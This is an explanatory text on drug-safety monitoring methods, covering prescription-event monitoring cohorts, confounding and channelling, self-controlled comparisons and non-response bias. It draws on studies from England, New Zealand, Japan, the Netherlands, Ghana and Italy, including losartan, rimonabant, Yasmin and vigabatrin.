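The timing of an event and the reasons for stopping a drug can both point to the wrong medicine, as they did with losartan, a blood-pressure drug. Doctors knew that ACE inhibitors, an older group of drugs, often caused a cough, but they did not think losartan did. Yet in the English study of losartan, cough was the most frequently reported event in the first month and the most common reason for stopping.

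In *Cough and angiotensin II receptor antagonists*, Mackay, Pearce and Mann (1999) sent further questionnaires to the doctors of the 101 patients who had stopped losartan because of a cough. The replies showed that 91% had previously taken an ACE inhibitor and 86% had already had a cough on one. Some were still coughing when their doctors switched them to losartan.

This channelling of patients with a cough towards the new drug led to confounding, which means that another cause of the event was more common among the medicine's users, so that cause's effect looked like the medicine's. Here, the cough left over from the previous treatment looked like an effect of the new drug.

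Mackay and colleagues then left out the first week and compared days 8 to 60 of treatment with losartan and with three ACE inhibitors, in cohorts of more than 9,000 patients per drug. The rates of cough on the ACE inhibitors were 1.5, 4.8 and 5.7 times the rate on losartan. A cough that began before a patient started losartan can last longer than a week, so losartan probably did not cause some of the coughs still counted against it. Removing them would make the difference larger, which strengthens the conclusion that losartan caused less coughing.

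The patients on the four drugs were similar in age, sex and reason for treatment, so adjusting for these would not have solved the problem. The important difference was in what they had taken before, and the unit discovered this only by writing to the doctors again.

### Comparing patients before and after they start

Researchers can ask about the months before treatment, when the patients were not taking the medicine, and compare them with the months after it began. The English unit did this for rimonabant, a weight-loss drug that European regulators suspected of causing depression. *Risk of depressive episodes with rimonabant* (2011) compares the six months before and after starting treatment in 10,011 patients who began between June 2006 and October 2008.

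| Patients | Depressive episodes | Patients affected before | Patients affected after | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,011 | Major | 147 | 168 | 1.14 (0.94 to 1.39) |
| | Minor | 825 | 829 | 1.00 (0.93 to 1.10) |
| 1,132 with a psychiatric history | Major | 91 | 73 | 0.80 (0.62 to 1.03) |
| | Minor | 367 | 220 | 0.59 (0.53 to 0.68) |
| 8,879 without one | Major | 56 | 95 | 1.7 (1.2 to 2.3) |
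| | Minor | 458 | 609 | 1.33 (1.20 to 1.48) |

Depression changed in opposite directions in two groups of rimonabant users, so the comparison for the whole cohort suggests that the drug had little or no effect. Among patients without a psychiatric history, 39 more had a major episode after starting the drug than before, or about four extra patients per 1,000. Among those with a history, depression became less common.

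Rimonabant probably did not cure depression in the second group. When it came on the market in June 2006, its product information included an instruction not to prescribe it to patients with uncontrolled serious psychiatric conditions, according to *The European Medicines Agency (EMEA) today recommended contraindicating Acomplia*, a notice on the website of the Saudi drug regulator, SFDA. A careful doctor would have waited for a depressed patient to recover before prescribing it. Such patients would then have had more depression before treatment than after it, even if the drug had no effect.

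The increase among the other patients is also uncertain, because doctors who had read the warning may have asked about mood more often once a patient was taking the drug. How the unit divided the patients could matter too. If doctors were more likely to mention a psychiatric history when a patient had recently been depressed, the group with a recorded history would contain too many of the earlier episodes and the other group too few.

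Placebo-controlled trials support the view that rimonabant did harm. NEJM Clinician describes a combined analysis of four trials with 4,105 obese patients, in which significantly more people stopped treatment because of depressed mood on rimonabant than on placebo. None of the four trials had shown a significant difference on its own. *Reasons for and time to discontinuation of rimonabant therapy* (Willemen, Mantel-Teeuwisse and colleagues, 2012) found that patients in the English cohort who stopped because of psychiatric events did so early. That timing fits a drug effect, but without the trials it would have been hard to tell how many of these patients would have become depressed anyway. The "no change" result for the whole cohort was therefore probably falsely reassuring.

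In its malaria programme, WHO also preferred to compare patients with themselves, using the week before treatment and the week after. Its handbook calls this "the most satisfactory method" of allowing for events that would have happened anyway. The handbook says that selecting matched control patients in advance would make the study artificial, because staff would no longer simply be observing normal care. Randomly giving patients one of two malaria medicines in the same place and period would allow a useful comparison, but the handbook still advises caution because the groups might differ.

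Relying on a comparison of the weeks before and after treatment seems too optimistic for symptoms of malaria. A child comes to the clinic after a bad week and should feel better the next week, once the parasites are gone. If the tablets make some children vomit, a drop in vomiting from malaria could hide it. The comparison is more useful for an ear infection or an abscess, though parents may forget minor problems from before the visit. It cannot work for deaths, because everyone in the cohort was alive when treatment began.

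### Studying only the people who had the event

The self-controlled case series is a more refined way to compare people with themselves. Researchers include only people who had the event and check whether it happened more often than expected during a defined risk period, such as the first 30 days of treatment.

Suppose 100 users of the imaginary blood-pressure tablet each had one fall during 360 days of observation, and the risk period is the 30 days after the first tablet. If the tablet had no effect, about eight of the falls (one-twelfth) would occur in those 30 days. If 25 do, dividing the daily rate in the risk period (25 ÷ 30) by the daily rate at other times (75 ÷ 330) gives a ratio of about 3.7.

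Some of these patients are frailer than others, but each patient is about as frail in the risk period as in the rest of the year. The method therefore removes the effect of any characteristic that stays constant, including ones that nobody recorded. It also takes less work, because researchers need detailed histories only for the 100 people who fell, not for the thousands of others in the cohort.

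It does not remove the effect of factors that change over time. If doctors prescribed the tablet just after patients' blood pressure had worsened, that change could explain some of the falls. Researchers can adjust for age or season, but they can rarely measure how ill someone was from week to week.

The event also must not affect whether the patient gets the medicine. If doctors avoided the tablet after a fall, few users would have fallen shortly before starting it. The time before treatment would look unusually safe, so the tablet would look more dangerous than it was. Fatal events cause a related problem, because a patient who dies has no later time to compare.

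Researchers also have to choose the risk period. In one test on 16 combinations of a medicine and a possible harm, the method flagged 13. It found all the sudden harms but did less well with those that developed slowly, and the results depended on the risk period chosen.

The ordinary green form limits how PEM researchers can use this method, because it covers only the time since the first prescription. A patient who takes the medicine throughout that time has no untreated period to compare. In a Modified PEM study, the English unit could ask about the months before the first prescription. It could also compare early and late treatment in the same person, but this would miss a harm that occurs at the same rate throughout treatment.

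### Comparing one monitored medicine with another

A centre that has monitored many medicines can compare them with each other. New Zealand's programme did this with celecoxib and rofecoxib, two arthritis painkillers of the same type. A chart in the WHO handbook divides 1,714 events on celecoxib and 982 on rofecoxib into 19 categories, such as circulatory, skin and psychiatric events, and shows the percentage of each drug's events in each category. A reviewer can quickly see whether one drug has an unusually tall bar.

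The bars show shares of events, though, not risks to patients. Suppose ten out of 1,000 patients get a rash on each of two medicines. Healthy travellers take one medicine and have 200 events in total. People with heart failure take the other and have 1,000. Rashes make up 5% of the travellers' events and 1% of the heart patients', so the travellers' medicine seems five times as likely to cause a rash, although the risk is the same.

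*Prescription-Event Monitoring* (2007) examines this problem in English data for ten medicines, comparing each with 81 others. Three of the ten had unusually many patients with few events. For those three, comparing shares of all events gave consistently higher scores than counting patients. The two methods usually flagged the same events, but apparently less often for these three. Researchers who know how many people took each medicine can avoid the problem by comparing rates.

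Even a fair comparison of rates shows only the difference between two medicines. The New Zealand programme later compared rates of blood clots, including heart attacks and strokes, in about 6,300 celecoxib users and 4,900 rofecoxib users. After adjustment for age, the rate on celecoxib was 0.94 times the rate on rofecoxib (95% interval 0.51 to 1.70). The English unit compared its own two cohorts, each with more than 15,000 patients, and also found no clear difference in heart events.

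These results did not show that celecoxib was safe, because rofecoxib itself increased the risk of heart attacks. The ratio would be about one if the two drugs were equally harmful or if both were harmless. The New Zealand interval was also wide, ranging from half the rofecoxib rate to 70% above it.

Comparing rofecoxib with older painkillers would have raised the problem of channelling again. *The trade-off between cardiovascular and gastrointestinal effects of rofecoxib* reports that, among Dutch patients in 2001, those starting rofecoxib were twice as likely to have a history of stomach or gut problems as those starting other anti-inflammatory painkillers. About 40% of the rofecoxib patients also had cardiovascular illness. A simple count of stomach bleeds or heart attacks would therefore have mixed the drug's effects with those of earlier illnesses.

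### What a single group can establish

A cohort of users can still show the most harm the medicine could have caused. In the invented headache example, 180 of the 10,000 patients had a headache in six months. If the doctors recorded every case, the medicine caused headaches in at most 180 people. If a ministry of health would accept that many cases, it does not need to know how many of them the medicine caused.

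A cohort can also provide good evidence that a medicine caused an event if the event is very rare without the medicine, or if its timing is hard to explain otherwise, as with the two children in Senegal whose tongues stuck out within hours of a dose.

A small, lasting increase in a common illness is much harder to establish, because researchers cannot tell from the cohort alone how many users would have fallen ill anyway. Comparing the cohort with national rates may not resolve this, because people who need the medicine are usually less healthy than the general population. Researchers can report the rate among users and treat any suspicion as a reason for a controlled study, or they can enrol a comparison group from the start, as some of the English hospital studies did.

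### Japan's attempt to enrol a comparison group

Japan's version of PEM, known as J-PEM, included a comparison group. It ran from 1997 to 2004, according to Takahashi, Ooba and colleagues (2022), in *Event Monitoring and Evaluation by Community Pharmacists in Japan*. Its researchers first considered finding patients through insurance claims, but this was difficult because the law did not separate research from the checking of medical bills, so they turned to individual pharmacies.

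In J-PEM, pharmacists registered people who were starting the new medicine and people who had recently started an older one for the same illness. According to Kiyoshi Kubota, J-PEM sent one questionnaire about each patient to the pharmacist and another to the doctor. The researchers looked for events that had made patients stop treatment or that somebody suspected were reactions. They also compared event rates in the two groups and, if the rates differed, checked whether differences between the patients could explain it.

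The first pilot compared troglitazone, a new diabetes drug, with older diabetes tablets. *Pilot study of prescription-event monitoring in Japan comparing troglitazone with alternative oral hypoglycemics* (Kubota, Kawabe and Hinotsu, 2001) reports that pharmacists returned 87% of 2,078 questionnaires, but doctors returned only 36% of 1,858. The pharmacists' answers showed significant differences between the groups for 11 kinds of event, and the doctors' answers for 10.

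Only abnormal liver function and weight gain were significantly more common on troglitazone in both sets of answers. The liver finding mattered because troglitazone could cause severe liver damage. But further analysis suggested that the difference in weight gain might have arisen because one group took their tablets more reliably. Agreement between doctors and pharmacists did not rule out confounding, since both were describing the same patients. Similarly, a difference in nausea might have arisen because the groups had different proportions of men and women.

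The second pilot compared losartan with older blood-pressure drugs, including ACE inhibitors, according to a publication list from the University of Tokyo's *Department of Pharmacoepidemiology*. The researchers sent 4,344 questionnaires to pharmacists and 3,517 to doctors. They also wanted to follow patients directly for several years, which required consent. Doctors handed out the consent forms, but only 422 patients agreed, about one for every eight questionnaires sent to doctors.

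Kawabe, Samizo and colleagues (2007), in *How to Minimize 'Lost to Follow-up' in a Cohort Study in Pharmacoepidemiology*, compared deaths among these patients with the number expected in the general population. Based on the replies to the first mailing, the ratio of observed to expected deaths five years after treatment began was 0.59. Letters and telephone calls to those who had not answered raised the ratio to 0.78. Municipal records then provided the vital status of almost all the remaining patients and raised it to 0.92, which showed that most of the apparent survival advantage had come from deaths the first mailing missed.

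These pilots suggest why J-PEM was hard to run. The researchers had to recruit pharmacies, get answers from two professionals about each patient and find enough users of older drugs as well as the new one. Patients in Japan can also change clinics without a referral letter. Of the 343 people who returned a completed form in the five-year survey, 21% had changed the clinic or hospital that treated their blood pressure. Their earlier records might not have followed them, whereas in England they would have.

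Japanese pharmacists had already begun a simpler scheme in 2002. They recorded events among people taking selected medicines, including many who had started long before. This made patients easier to find, but the scheme did not follow everyone from the first dose and had no comparison group.

Takahashi and colleagues tried to restore both features in a pilot study of pemafibrate, a new drug for high levels of fat in the blood. Pharmacists used their records to identify 1,294 people who had started it in September 2019 and 508 who had started an older drug, fenofibrate. They followed both groups for up to four months. At least one event occurred in 11.8% of the pemafibrate patients and 8.3% of the fenofibrate patients.

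Doctors added a blood-pressure drug for 47 patients on pemafibrate and six on fenofibrate. After adjustment for differences between the groups, patients on pemafibrate were 3.2 times as likely to have one added (95% interval 1.36 to 7.52). Pharmacists recorded a rise in blood pressure in 17 patients on pemafibrate and two on fenofibrate, a difference that was not statistically significant. They thought pemafibrate was an unlikely cause of eight of the 17 rises.

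The researchers excluded anyone who had switched between the two drugs, which avoided the kind of mistake that made losartan seem to cause coughing. But many pemafibrate users had previously taken fenofibrate, so this fairer comparison left out an important group of the new drug's users. The pilot also had to wait until pemafibrate had been on sale for more than a year, because Japan generally limits prescriptions for a new medicine to 14 days at a time during its first year. The pilot therefore could not include the earliest users, whom the English unit had deliberately enrolled.

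## Who fails to enrol or reply, and does asking users directly help?

A monitoring programme can lose people because they are never identified as users of the medicine, because they decline to take part, or because nobody reports what happened to them afterwards. Asking users directly reveals symptoms that doctors rarely report, but web-based programmes in the Netherlands and Italy reached only a tiny share of users. In the Netherlands, the patients who joined were also younger and healthier than the rest.

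### How much can missing replies change a rate?

Because the English unit did not need patients' consent, many of its losses came from doctors who did not return their forms. The response rate was about 50% in standard PEM and a median of 64% in Modified PEM, where the unit paid doctors.

Missing patients reduce statistical power, which the unit can make up for by sending more forms. They may also differ from the other patients, causing non-response bias, which sending more forms would not fix. A GP may find it easier to fill in a form for a patient who still comes in for repeat prescriptions than for one who felt ill, stopped the tablets after a week and went elsewhere. The unit would then underestimate the harm. But a GP who remembers a bad reaction may also be keener to reply than one with nothing to report, and the unit would then overestimate it. The DSRU acknowledges that it cannot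 easily measure which effect is larger.

Suppose the unit sends out forms for 10,000 patients and gets 5,000 back. Fifty of those patients, or 1%, had a fall. If the other 5,000 patients had half that risk, they had another 25 falls, and the true rate is 75 in 10,000, or 0.75%. If they had double the risk, they had another 100 falls, and the true rate is 1.5%.

The general formula is:

true rate = p × [r + (1 − r) × k]

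Here p is the rate among patients with replies, r is the share of patients with replies, and k is the risk among patients without replies divided by the risk among patients with replies. The table uses an observed rate (p) of 1%.

| Share of patients with replies | True rate if the others have half the risk | True rate if the others have double the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.98% | 1.05% |
| 64% | 0.82% | 1.36% |
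| 50% | 0.75% | 1.50% |
| 3% | 0.52% | 1.97% |

Sending 20,000 forms to get 10,000 back does not reduce this error. The unit would have twice as many falls to count and a narrower confidence interval, but the interval would still be centred on 1%.

Comparisons within the cohort can sometimes stay accurate despite missing patients. If falls are twice as common in the first month as later, and doctors fail to reply equally often about early and late falls, the recorded ratio will still be two. But if the missing patients are mostly people who stopped the tablets after an early fall, the data will miss a larger share of first-month falls and the ratio will shrink.

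### Why doctors did not reply

The DSRU had an unusually poor response to its study of irbesartan, a blood-pressure drug that came on the British market in September 1997, so it asked doctors why they had not replied. The manufacturer was running its own safety study at the same time, and the unit wanted to know whether this had discouraged them. Key, Layton and Shakir (2002), in *Results of a postal survey of the reasons for non-response by doctors*, report that the unit sent out 14,502 second forms with a list of possible reasons to tick.

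The most common reason was being too busy (31%), followed by lack of payment (13%). Only 3.4% of answers mentioned another study. Key and colleagues concluded that workload mattered far more than the manufacturer's study, and that participation would probably fall if research remained unpaid extra work.

Doctors returned only 21% of the second forms in this survey. The busiest doctors were probably the least likely to reply, so the survey may understate how much workload mattered.

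### Inviting patients through pharmacies

In 2006 the Netherlands Pharmacovigilance Centre Lareb, which runs the country's voluntary reporting system, began to collect information from patients through web questionnaires, without involving doctors.

In Lareb's studies in the Netherlands, pharmacies used their records to identify patients who were getting a medicine for the first time. The pharmacies gave these patients information about the study, and patients could then register online with their email address. In its study of duloxetine, a medicine for depression and nerve pain, Lareb sent patients questionnaires two weeks, six weeks, three months and six months after they started taking it. Anyone who did not answer got a reminder five days later.

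Lareb asked these patients about possible reactions to the medicine, whereas the English and New Zealand programmes asked doctors about all events. The woman might not have told Lareb about her broken leg, because she would have had to suspect the tablet first. Lareb also stopped sending questionnaires to patients once they stopped taking duloxetine, so it could miss symptoms that began afterwards.

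*Intensive monitoring of duloxetine* (Härmark, van Puijenbroek and van Grootheest, 2012) reports that 398 patients registered between November 2006 and April 2008, or 3.5% of everyone in the country who received a first prescription for the drug. Only 303 of them answered at least one questionnaire, so Lareb had information about reactions from fewer than 3% of new users, close to the bottom row of the table.

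In a similar study of pregabalin, another medicine for nerve pain, 1,051 of the patients who registered (76.5%) answered at least once (Härmark, van Puijenbroek and van Grootheest, 2013, *Het volgen van bijwerkingen in de tijd met webbased intensive monitoring*). Lareb asked the same people several times, so it could see that the most common reactions began early and that some patients recovered without stopping the drug.

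Most of the loss came before registration. The figure of 3.5% does not show how many people refused, because it also counts patients whose pharmacies never invited them. Lareb later sent a postal questionnaire to patients who had started a diabetes medicine but had not joined. Many of these apparent refusers had never had a real chance to join. The main reason they gave was that they had not received the information in the pharmacy, according to *Non-response in a pharmacy and patient-based intensive monitoring system* (Härmark, Huls and colleagues, 2014).

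Pharmacies were an even greater obstacle in New Zealand, where researchers tried to monitor ginkgo, a herbal product that people buy without a prescription. They invited 213 community pharmacies in the Auckland area, and three took part. Staff at these pharmacies recorded each sale and gave the buyer a card inviting them to complete a web questionnaire, but no buyers joined between October 2015 and January 2016.

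The researchers tried again in May 2016 with all natural health products. For two weeks, 18 pharmacies handed out cards, and four buyers joined. The researchers concluded that such studies were not feasible for the time being, and pharmacists suggested simpler procedures. New Zealand's pharmacists had sent prescription details to the national monitoring programme for decades, but they already had a record of each prescription, whereas nobody normally records who buys products such as ginkgo.

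### How did the Dutch volunteers differ from other patients?

Härmark and colleagues found that participants in Lareb's diabetes studies were on average 4.5 years younger than invited patients who did not respond, and took fewer other medicines. *Representativeness of diabetes patients participating in a web‐based adverse drug reaction monitoring* (Härmark, Alberts and colleagues, 2013) compared participants with a separate group of Dutch diabetes patients. The participants had an average age of 59, compared with 65 in the other group, and had been on diabetes treatment for 3.7 years, compared with 5.5. Men made up 59% of the participants and 51% of the comparison group.

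Older patients with several illnesses may be more likely to have a bad reaction, so these differences could make a medicine look safer than it is. Härmark (2012) argues in her thesis, *Web-based intensive monitoring a patient based pharmacovigilance tool*, that researchers can correct for them when applying the results to all patients. They could, for example, give more weight to older participants' answers. But this works only if the 75-year-olds who register for a web study resemble those who do not, and those comfortable with email may well be in better health.

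There is also a bias in the other direction. In the duloxetine study, 79% of the patients who answered a questionnaire reported a suspected reaction. Härmark and colleagues thought this was surprisingly high and considered whether patients with a reaction had been more likely to answer. They found no difference in age, sex or dose between patients who answered and those who had only registered. This is weak evidence against such a bias, because patients of the same age and sex on the same dose can still differ in whether they feel sick. Channelling may also have raised the figure, because about 40% of those who answered a question about earlier treatment had already tried another medicine for the same condition and may have tolerated such drugs badly.

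### What do patients report better than doctors, and what do they miss?

Patients are better than health professionals at describing how a reaction affects their lives. Rolfes (2018), in *Patient participation in pharmacovigilance*, summarises comparisons of the voluntary reports that patients and health professionals sent to Lareb. Patients described the effect on daily life in 17% of their reports, and professionals in 2%. Patients stated in over 85% of their reports whether they had recovered, while professionals gave this information in 68% of theirs. Patients seemed more willing to mention weight gain and sexual problems, which can be awkward to raise with a doctor. In Britain, tiredness, joint pain and suicidal thoughts were among the 20 reactions patients reported most often, but not among the professionals' top 20.

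Two patients in the duloxetine study felt something like small electric shocks in the head, a symptom that a doctor might not report. Härmark and colleagues note that Lareb hears about this sensation mainly from patients. With related antidepressants, it usually occurs when people stop the drug, which is when Lareb stopped sending questionnaires.

Professionals report harms that need an examination or a laboratory test to detect more often than patients do. *Indirect and Direct 65+ Patient Reporting of Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drug-Induced Adverse Drug Reactions* found that, in reports about anti-inflammatory painkillers in older people, professionals mentioned kidney failure and bleeding much more often, while patients more often mentioned pain, headache and fatigue. However, *Comparison of the Completeness of Spontaneously Reported Adverse Drug Reactions* found that the two groups'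 reports were about equally complete overall, although professionals more often gave the patient's age and sex and how the patient had taken the drug.

All these comparisons used voluntary reports, so they show what each group chooses to mention. A patient may answer a direct question about bleeding perfectly well.

Deaths and very serious illnesses are the biggest gap in what patients can report. In the duloxetine study, a 54-year-old man became severely dehydrated, fell into a coma and died. Lareb learned of his death because his wife reported it. If he had lived alone, his questionnaires would have gone unanswered, as many others did.

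### Telephoning patients in Ghana

Researchers in a largely rural district of Ghana had much more success by telephoning patients. *Feasibility and cost of using mobile phones for capturing drug safety information* (Kukula, Dodoo and colleagues, 2015) describes 4,270 patients who were treated for malaria at 21 health facilities between February and December 2011. About 87% gave a telephone number, and staff made a test call before the patient left the clinic. A field officer later telephoned the patients, and went by motorbike to the homes of those who had no telephone, preferred not to use one, or could not be reached in three attempts.

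The researchers obtained answers about 4,124 patients, or 97%. They interviewed 65% of these by telephone and 35% at home. Most calls succeeded at the first attempt, and the average call lasted just under four minutes. Home visits cost more, although the paper gives two very different average costs per visit, $3.20 and $14.74.

Home visits uncovered about 56 adverse events per 100 patients, and telephone calls about 38. Kukula and colleagues conclude that patients reported more events by telephone, but this is true only of the total, because the researchers telephoned many more people than they visited. Patients may tell a visitor more than they tell a stranger on the telephone. However, the researchers did not assign patients to calls or visits at random, and patients without a telephone may have been poorer or in worse health. More of the home visits also took place after the first week,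 which gave patients more time to have an event.

If the researchers had relied on the telephone alone, they would have missed more than a third of these patients, and perhaps the ones with the most to report.

Keeping in touch with users for several weeks is harder than reaching them once. *Exposure to anti-malarial drugs and monitoring of adverse drug reactions* describes a study that used free mobile-phone calls to monitor 100 volunteers for 28 days in Sagamu, Nigeria, where people buy malaria tablets from shops. The response was 57% in the first 24 hours and 33% by day four, according to *Patient Participation and the Use of Ehealth Tools for Pharmacoviligance*, and few people completed the 28 days.

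### Self-reporting after vaccination

COVID-19 vaccination seemed well suited to web-based monitoring because millions of people received a new product on known dates. In the United States, newly vaccinated people could report symptoms through v-safe, a national smartphone system. The European Medicines Agency supported the Covid Vaccine Monitor, in which people in 13 countries reported their own symptoms.

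In Italy, about 30 organisations took part in this project. They covered around 100 vaccination centres and advertised the study with posters, videos and social media. *Cohort event monitoring of safety of COVID-19 vaccines* (Luxi, Bellitto and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Italian study enrolled 1,229 people at their first dose. Italians received 22.4 million first doses over the same period, so the study enrolled about one in 18,000 of the people who received a first dose.

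Italy began vaccinating in late December 2020, but the study did not open until June 2021, after many of the oldest and most vulnerable people had had their first dose. This is partly why nobody aged 80 or over joined at the first dose, and very few people with weakened immune systems did. The Dutch study opened in February 2021 because Lareb already had a working system.

About 70% of the Italians who enrolled at the first dose completed the first follow-up questionnaire. Staff at many centres helped people register and fill in the initial form, but could not help with questionnaires that arrived by email weeks later. People who were not pregnant, immunocompromised or in another group of special interest were more likely to drop out, perhaps because they had less reason to worry.

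Luxi and colleagues describe several ways their reaction rates could be wrong. People could register up to two days after the injection, so someone who had already developed a fever had an extra reason to join. The researchers also left out people who completed only the initial form, many of whom probably had nothing to report. Both would make reactions look more common. But a participant who went to hospital might have been too ill to answer, which would make serious reactions look rarer.

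The study could still give a reasonable picture of sore arms and fever, but it was far too small to assess rare harms. If none of the 892 people in the first-dose analysis had a particular serious reaction, the researchers could rule out only a risk above about one in 300.

Researchers can avoid part of the registration problem by enrolling people before they are vaccinated. *Cohort profile* describes how researchers on Denmark's BiCoVac study sent the first questionnaire in May 2021, before the general population under 65 could get the vaccine. A reaction to the injection could not have prompted someone to join then. People can still drop out later, though.

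Official records can also help researchers find people. For a later study of the HPV vaccine, which protects against several cancers, the Dutch public health institute sent Lareb's invitation to parents of children due for vaccination at about age ten. Raethke, Gorter and colleagues (2025) report in *Frequency, Timing, Burden and Recurrence of Adverse Events Following Immunization* that parents of 3,877 children completed the initial questionnaire. Of these, 79% answered after the first dose and 57% after the second, which came about half a year later.

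About 81% of the parents who answered after the first dose had a degree from a university or a university of applied sciences, a far higher share than in the Dutch population. None of the children had a recorded serious event, but Raethke and colleagues point out that a family might have left the study because their child had one.

Poorer countries relied especially heavily on this kind of evidence. *Landscape review of active vaccine safety surveillance activities for COVID-19 vaccines globally* (2024) identified 24 monitoring activities in low- and middle-income countries, of which 18 were planned cohort event monitoring studies. It concludes that most of the vaccines used mainly in those countries probably lack robust safety evidence. *COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Monitoring Studies in Low- and Middle-Income Countries (LMICs)* found that 52 of 58 studies used self-reported information and 56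 had no comparison group.

### Which remedies have worked?

Paying doctors may help, but the evidence is mixed. Response was higher in Modified PEM even though the form was longer, which is encouraging. But the unit did not choose at random which doctors to pay. In studies that sent a short eligibility form first, doctors who never answer questionnaires had also dropped out before the unit calculated the response rate.

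*Maximising response from GPs to questionnaire surveys* reports a randomised test in which neither an incentive nor a shorter form made a statistically significant difference to the response rate. Researchers posted 800 questionnaires to GPs, half of them in a shortened version and half with an incentive. The response was 21% with the incentive and 23% without it, and 23% for the short version and 21% for the standard one. Of the 74 GPs who sent back only minimal information, 69 said they had too little time and five said the questionnaire was too long. This was a general survey, and a GP might make more effort for a form about one of their own patients. Still, there is little reason to expect a shorter form alone to bring in many more replies.

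The case for using several ways to contact people is stronger. In Ghana, home visits reached people whom the researchers could not interview by telephone. In Ethiopia, a randomised trial compared text messages, telephone interviews and diary cards after vaccination, and 320 of 396 participants responded after one week. A significantly higher share reported in the telephone group than in the other two, according to *Active surveillance of immunization adverse effects*. Text messages are cheap, but they are easy to ignore and no use to someone who cannot read.

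Checking official records is the best way to find missed deaths. In the Japanese study of blood-pressure patients, municipal records revealed deaths that letters and telephone calls had missed. This requires a reliable register of deaths, permission to use the records, and each patient's name or identity number rather than just an email address.

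## What did the programmes detect, what did they cost, and why did some close?

New Zealand's programme usually told the regulator about a suspected reaction before anyone had published on it. In England, two studies of well-known medicines measured harms that doctors already suspected. New Zealand's programme closed in 2013, and in 2024 the charity behind the English unit spent more than twice as much as it received.

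### New Zealand's early signals

According to Coulter, the New Zealand programme recorded 153 signals in ten years and sent 132 of them (86%) to the regulator before anything about them appeared in the medical literature. The signals came from 11 drugs, an average of about 14 per drug. If the cohorts for these drugs were of average size, the staff followed about 120,000 people and found about one signal per 800 people.

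These figures are good evidence that event monitoring can find unknown harms, but they probably overstate how well it works. Coulter was judging his own programme. Three "probable" cases could count as a signal, and such a low threshold makes both early detection and false signals more likely. Some of the reports behind the signals were voluntary, so the national centre might have noticed some of the same reactions without following patients. A manufacturer or a foreign regulator may also have had similar reports long before a journal published them.

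In July 2004, 35 doctors from 16 countries published an open letter in the *BMJ* to New Zealand's health minister, protesting that the government was dismantling the programme. Sumner Burstyn, in *IMMP / The Independent Safety Monitoring Board*, quotes their claim that it had enabled New Zealand to "lead the world in taking regulatory action" over two antidepressants. Mianserin could cause agranulocytosis, the loss of an important type of white blood cell, and nefazodone could damage the liver.

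If the doctors were right, the programme found these two harms early enough for New Zealand's regulator to act first. A few cases of agranulocytosis would have been enough to suggest a problem. Liver damage is harder to interpret because alcohol, infections and other medicines can also cause it. The doctors' claim comes from a letter written to save the programme, so it is weaker evidence than a dated list of cases would be.

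Several later signals concerned events that a doctor would be unlikely to report voluntarily. The staff noticed nosebleeds in patients taking the antipsychotic risperidone, memory loss in patients taking the weight-loss drug sibutramine, and pain that the migraine drug sumatriptan seemed to trigger. A GP who hears about a nosebleed from a patient with schizophrenia has little reason to blame the antipsychotic. A patient taking sumatriptan may not think that a drug meant to relieve pain could cause it.

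The results for arthritis painkillers were more mixed. Besides the disturbed vision, the programme found psychiatric symptoms with both celecoxib and rofecoxib, and psoriasis, a skin disease, with rofecoxib. But it could not show that rofecoxib caused heart attacks, the harm the drug is now best known for.

### Blood clots on a new contraceptive pill

All combined contraceptive pills slightly raise the risk of blood clots. When Yasmin, a pill containing the new hormone drospirenone, came onto the British market, doctors did not know whether it raised the risk more than older pills did. The official assessment before approval mentioned only one suspected clot in the lungs and stated that the studies were too small for a reliable conclusion.

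Individual cases then began to appear. *Thromboembolism associated with the new contraceptive Yasmin* describes a 45-year-old woman who had a clot in her leg after two months on the pill and a 50-year-old who had one after three months. A 35-year-old had a clot in her lungs after 17 days, but she had given birth four months before she started the pill, which also raises the risk.

The English unit's study came after others had found the harm. *Deep vein thrombosis and pulmonary embolism* (Pearce, Layton and colleagues, 2005) reports that 13 of 15,645 women had a clot, five in a deep vein and eight in the lungs. All 13 had at least one other possible risk factor. The rate was 13.7 per 10,000 woman-years, with a 95% interval of 7.3 to 23.4, so the women had taken the pill for about 9,500 years in total, or about seven months each on average.

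That rate is surprisingly high. The British regulator's later notice, *Yasmin*, puts the yearly number of clots at about one per 10,000 women who take no pill and three or four per 10,000 healthy women who take Yasmin. Even the lower end of the English interval is about twice the regulator's figure for Yasmin.

The choice of patients may explain part of the gap. The regulator's figure is for healthy women, whereas GPs may have given the new pill to women who had done badly on older ones. Clots are also most common in the first months on a pill, and the women in the English cohort were new users. The unit sent doctors a further questionnaire about every possible clot, so it probably missed few of the cases that GPs had recorded.

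The study had no comparison group, so it could not show whether Yasmin was more dangerous than an older pill. The regulator eventually concluded that Yasmin was riskier than pills containing levonorgestrel, an older hormone. Such differences are far too small for one cohort to detect. Researchers would need to follow about 550,000 women in each group for a year to distinguish a yearly rate of four clots per 10,000 women from a rate of three, according to the formula for comparing two groups.

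### Severe skin reactions to arthritis drugs

The English unit also measured a known harm, Stevens-Johnson syndrome, in which the skin blisters and peels. Doctors had reported it in patients taking celecoxib, rofecoxib and related painkillers. *Serious skin reactions and selective COX-2 inhibitors* describes how the unit searched its studies of four of these drugs, with 52,644 patients in total, and found nine serious skin reactions.

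The unit asked the prescribing doctors for more detail, but they returned only six questionnaires. A research fellow judged whether the drug could have caused each case, and a consultant dermatologist reviewed the judgements. They classified four cases as possibly related to the drug. All four were Stevens-Johnson syndrome and began within two weeks of starting treatment. The patient on rofecoxib had a history of allergy and had once had asthma after taking ibuprofen, another painkiller.

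Four cases among 52,644 patients is about one in 13,000. With so few cases, the true risk could plausibly be anywhere between one in 5,000 and one in 48,000. The estimate was useful to doctors who knew about the reaction and wanted to know how worried to be. It was also somewhat reassuring, although unanswered questionnaires and unreturned green forms could have hidden other cases.

Each of the four drugs had one such case. Someone who read the results for a single drug would have seen one patient with a "possible" reaction, too little for a signal by Coulter's rules. The pattern appeared only when the unit combined the four studies, which it did because doctors elsewhere had raised the suspicion.

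### Vigabatrin and the harm that patients did not notice

A very common harm can still be missing from doctors' notes. Vigabatrin, an epilepsy drug, went on sale in Britain in 1989. The Royal College of Ophthalmologists' *The ocular side effects of vigabatrin (Sabril)* (2008) reports that fewer than one patient in 1,000 had noticeable narrowing of the visual field or disease of the retina during the drug's development. Occasional reports of visual field defects followed the launch.

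*Severe persistent visual field constriction associated with vigabatrin* (Eke, Talbot and Lawden, 1997) described three patients with severe and lasting visual field loss. One was a 22-year-old woman who complained of tunnel vision 37 months after she started the drug. In 1999, the British authorities advised that only epilepsy specialists should start patients on vigabatrin.

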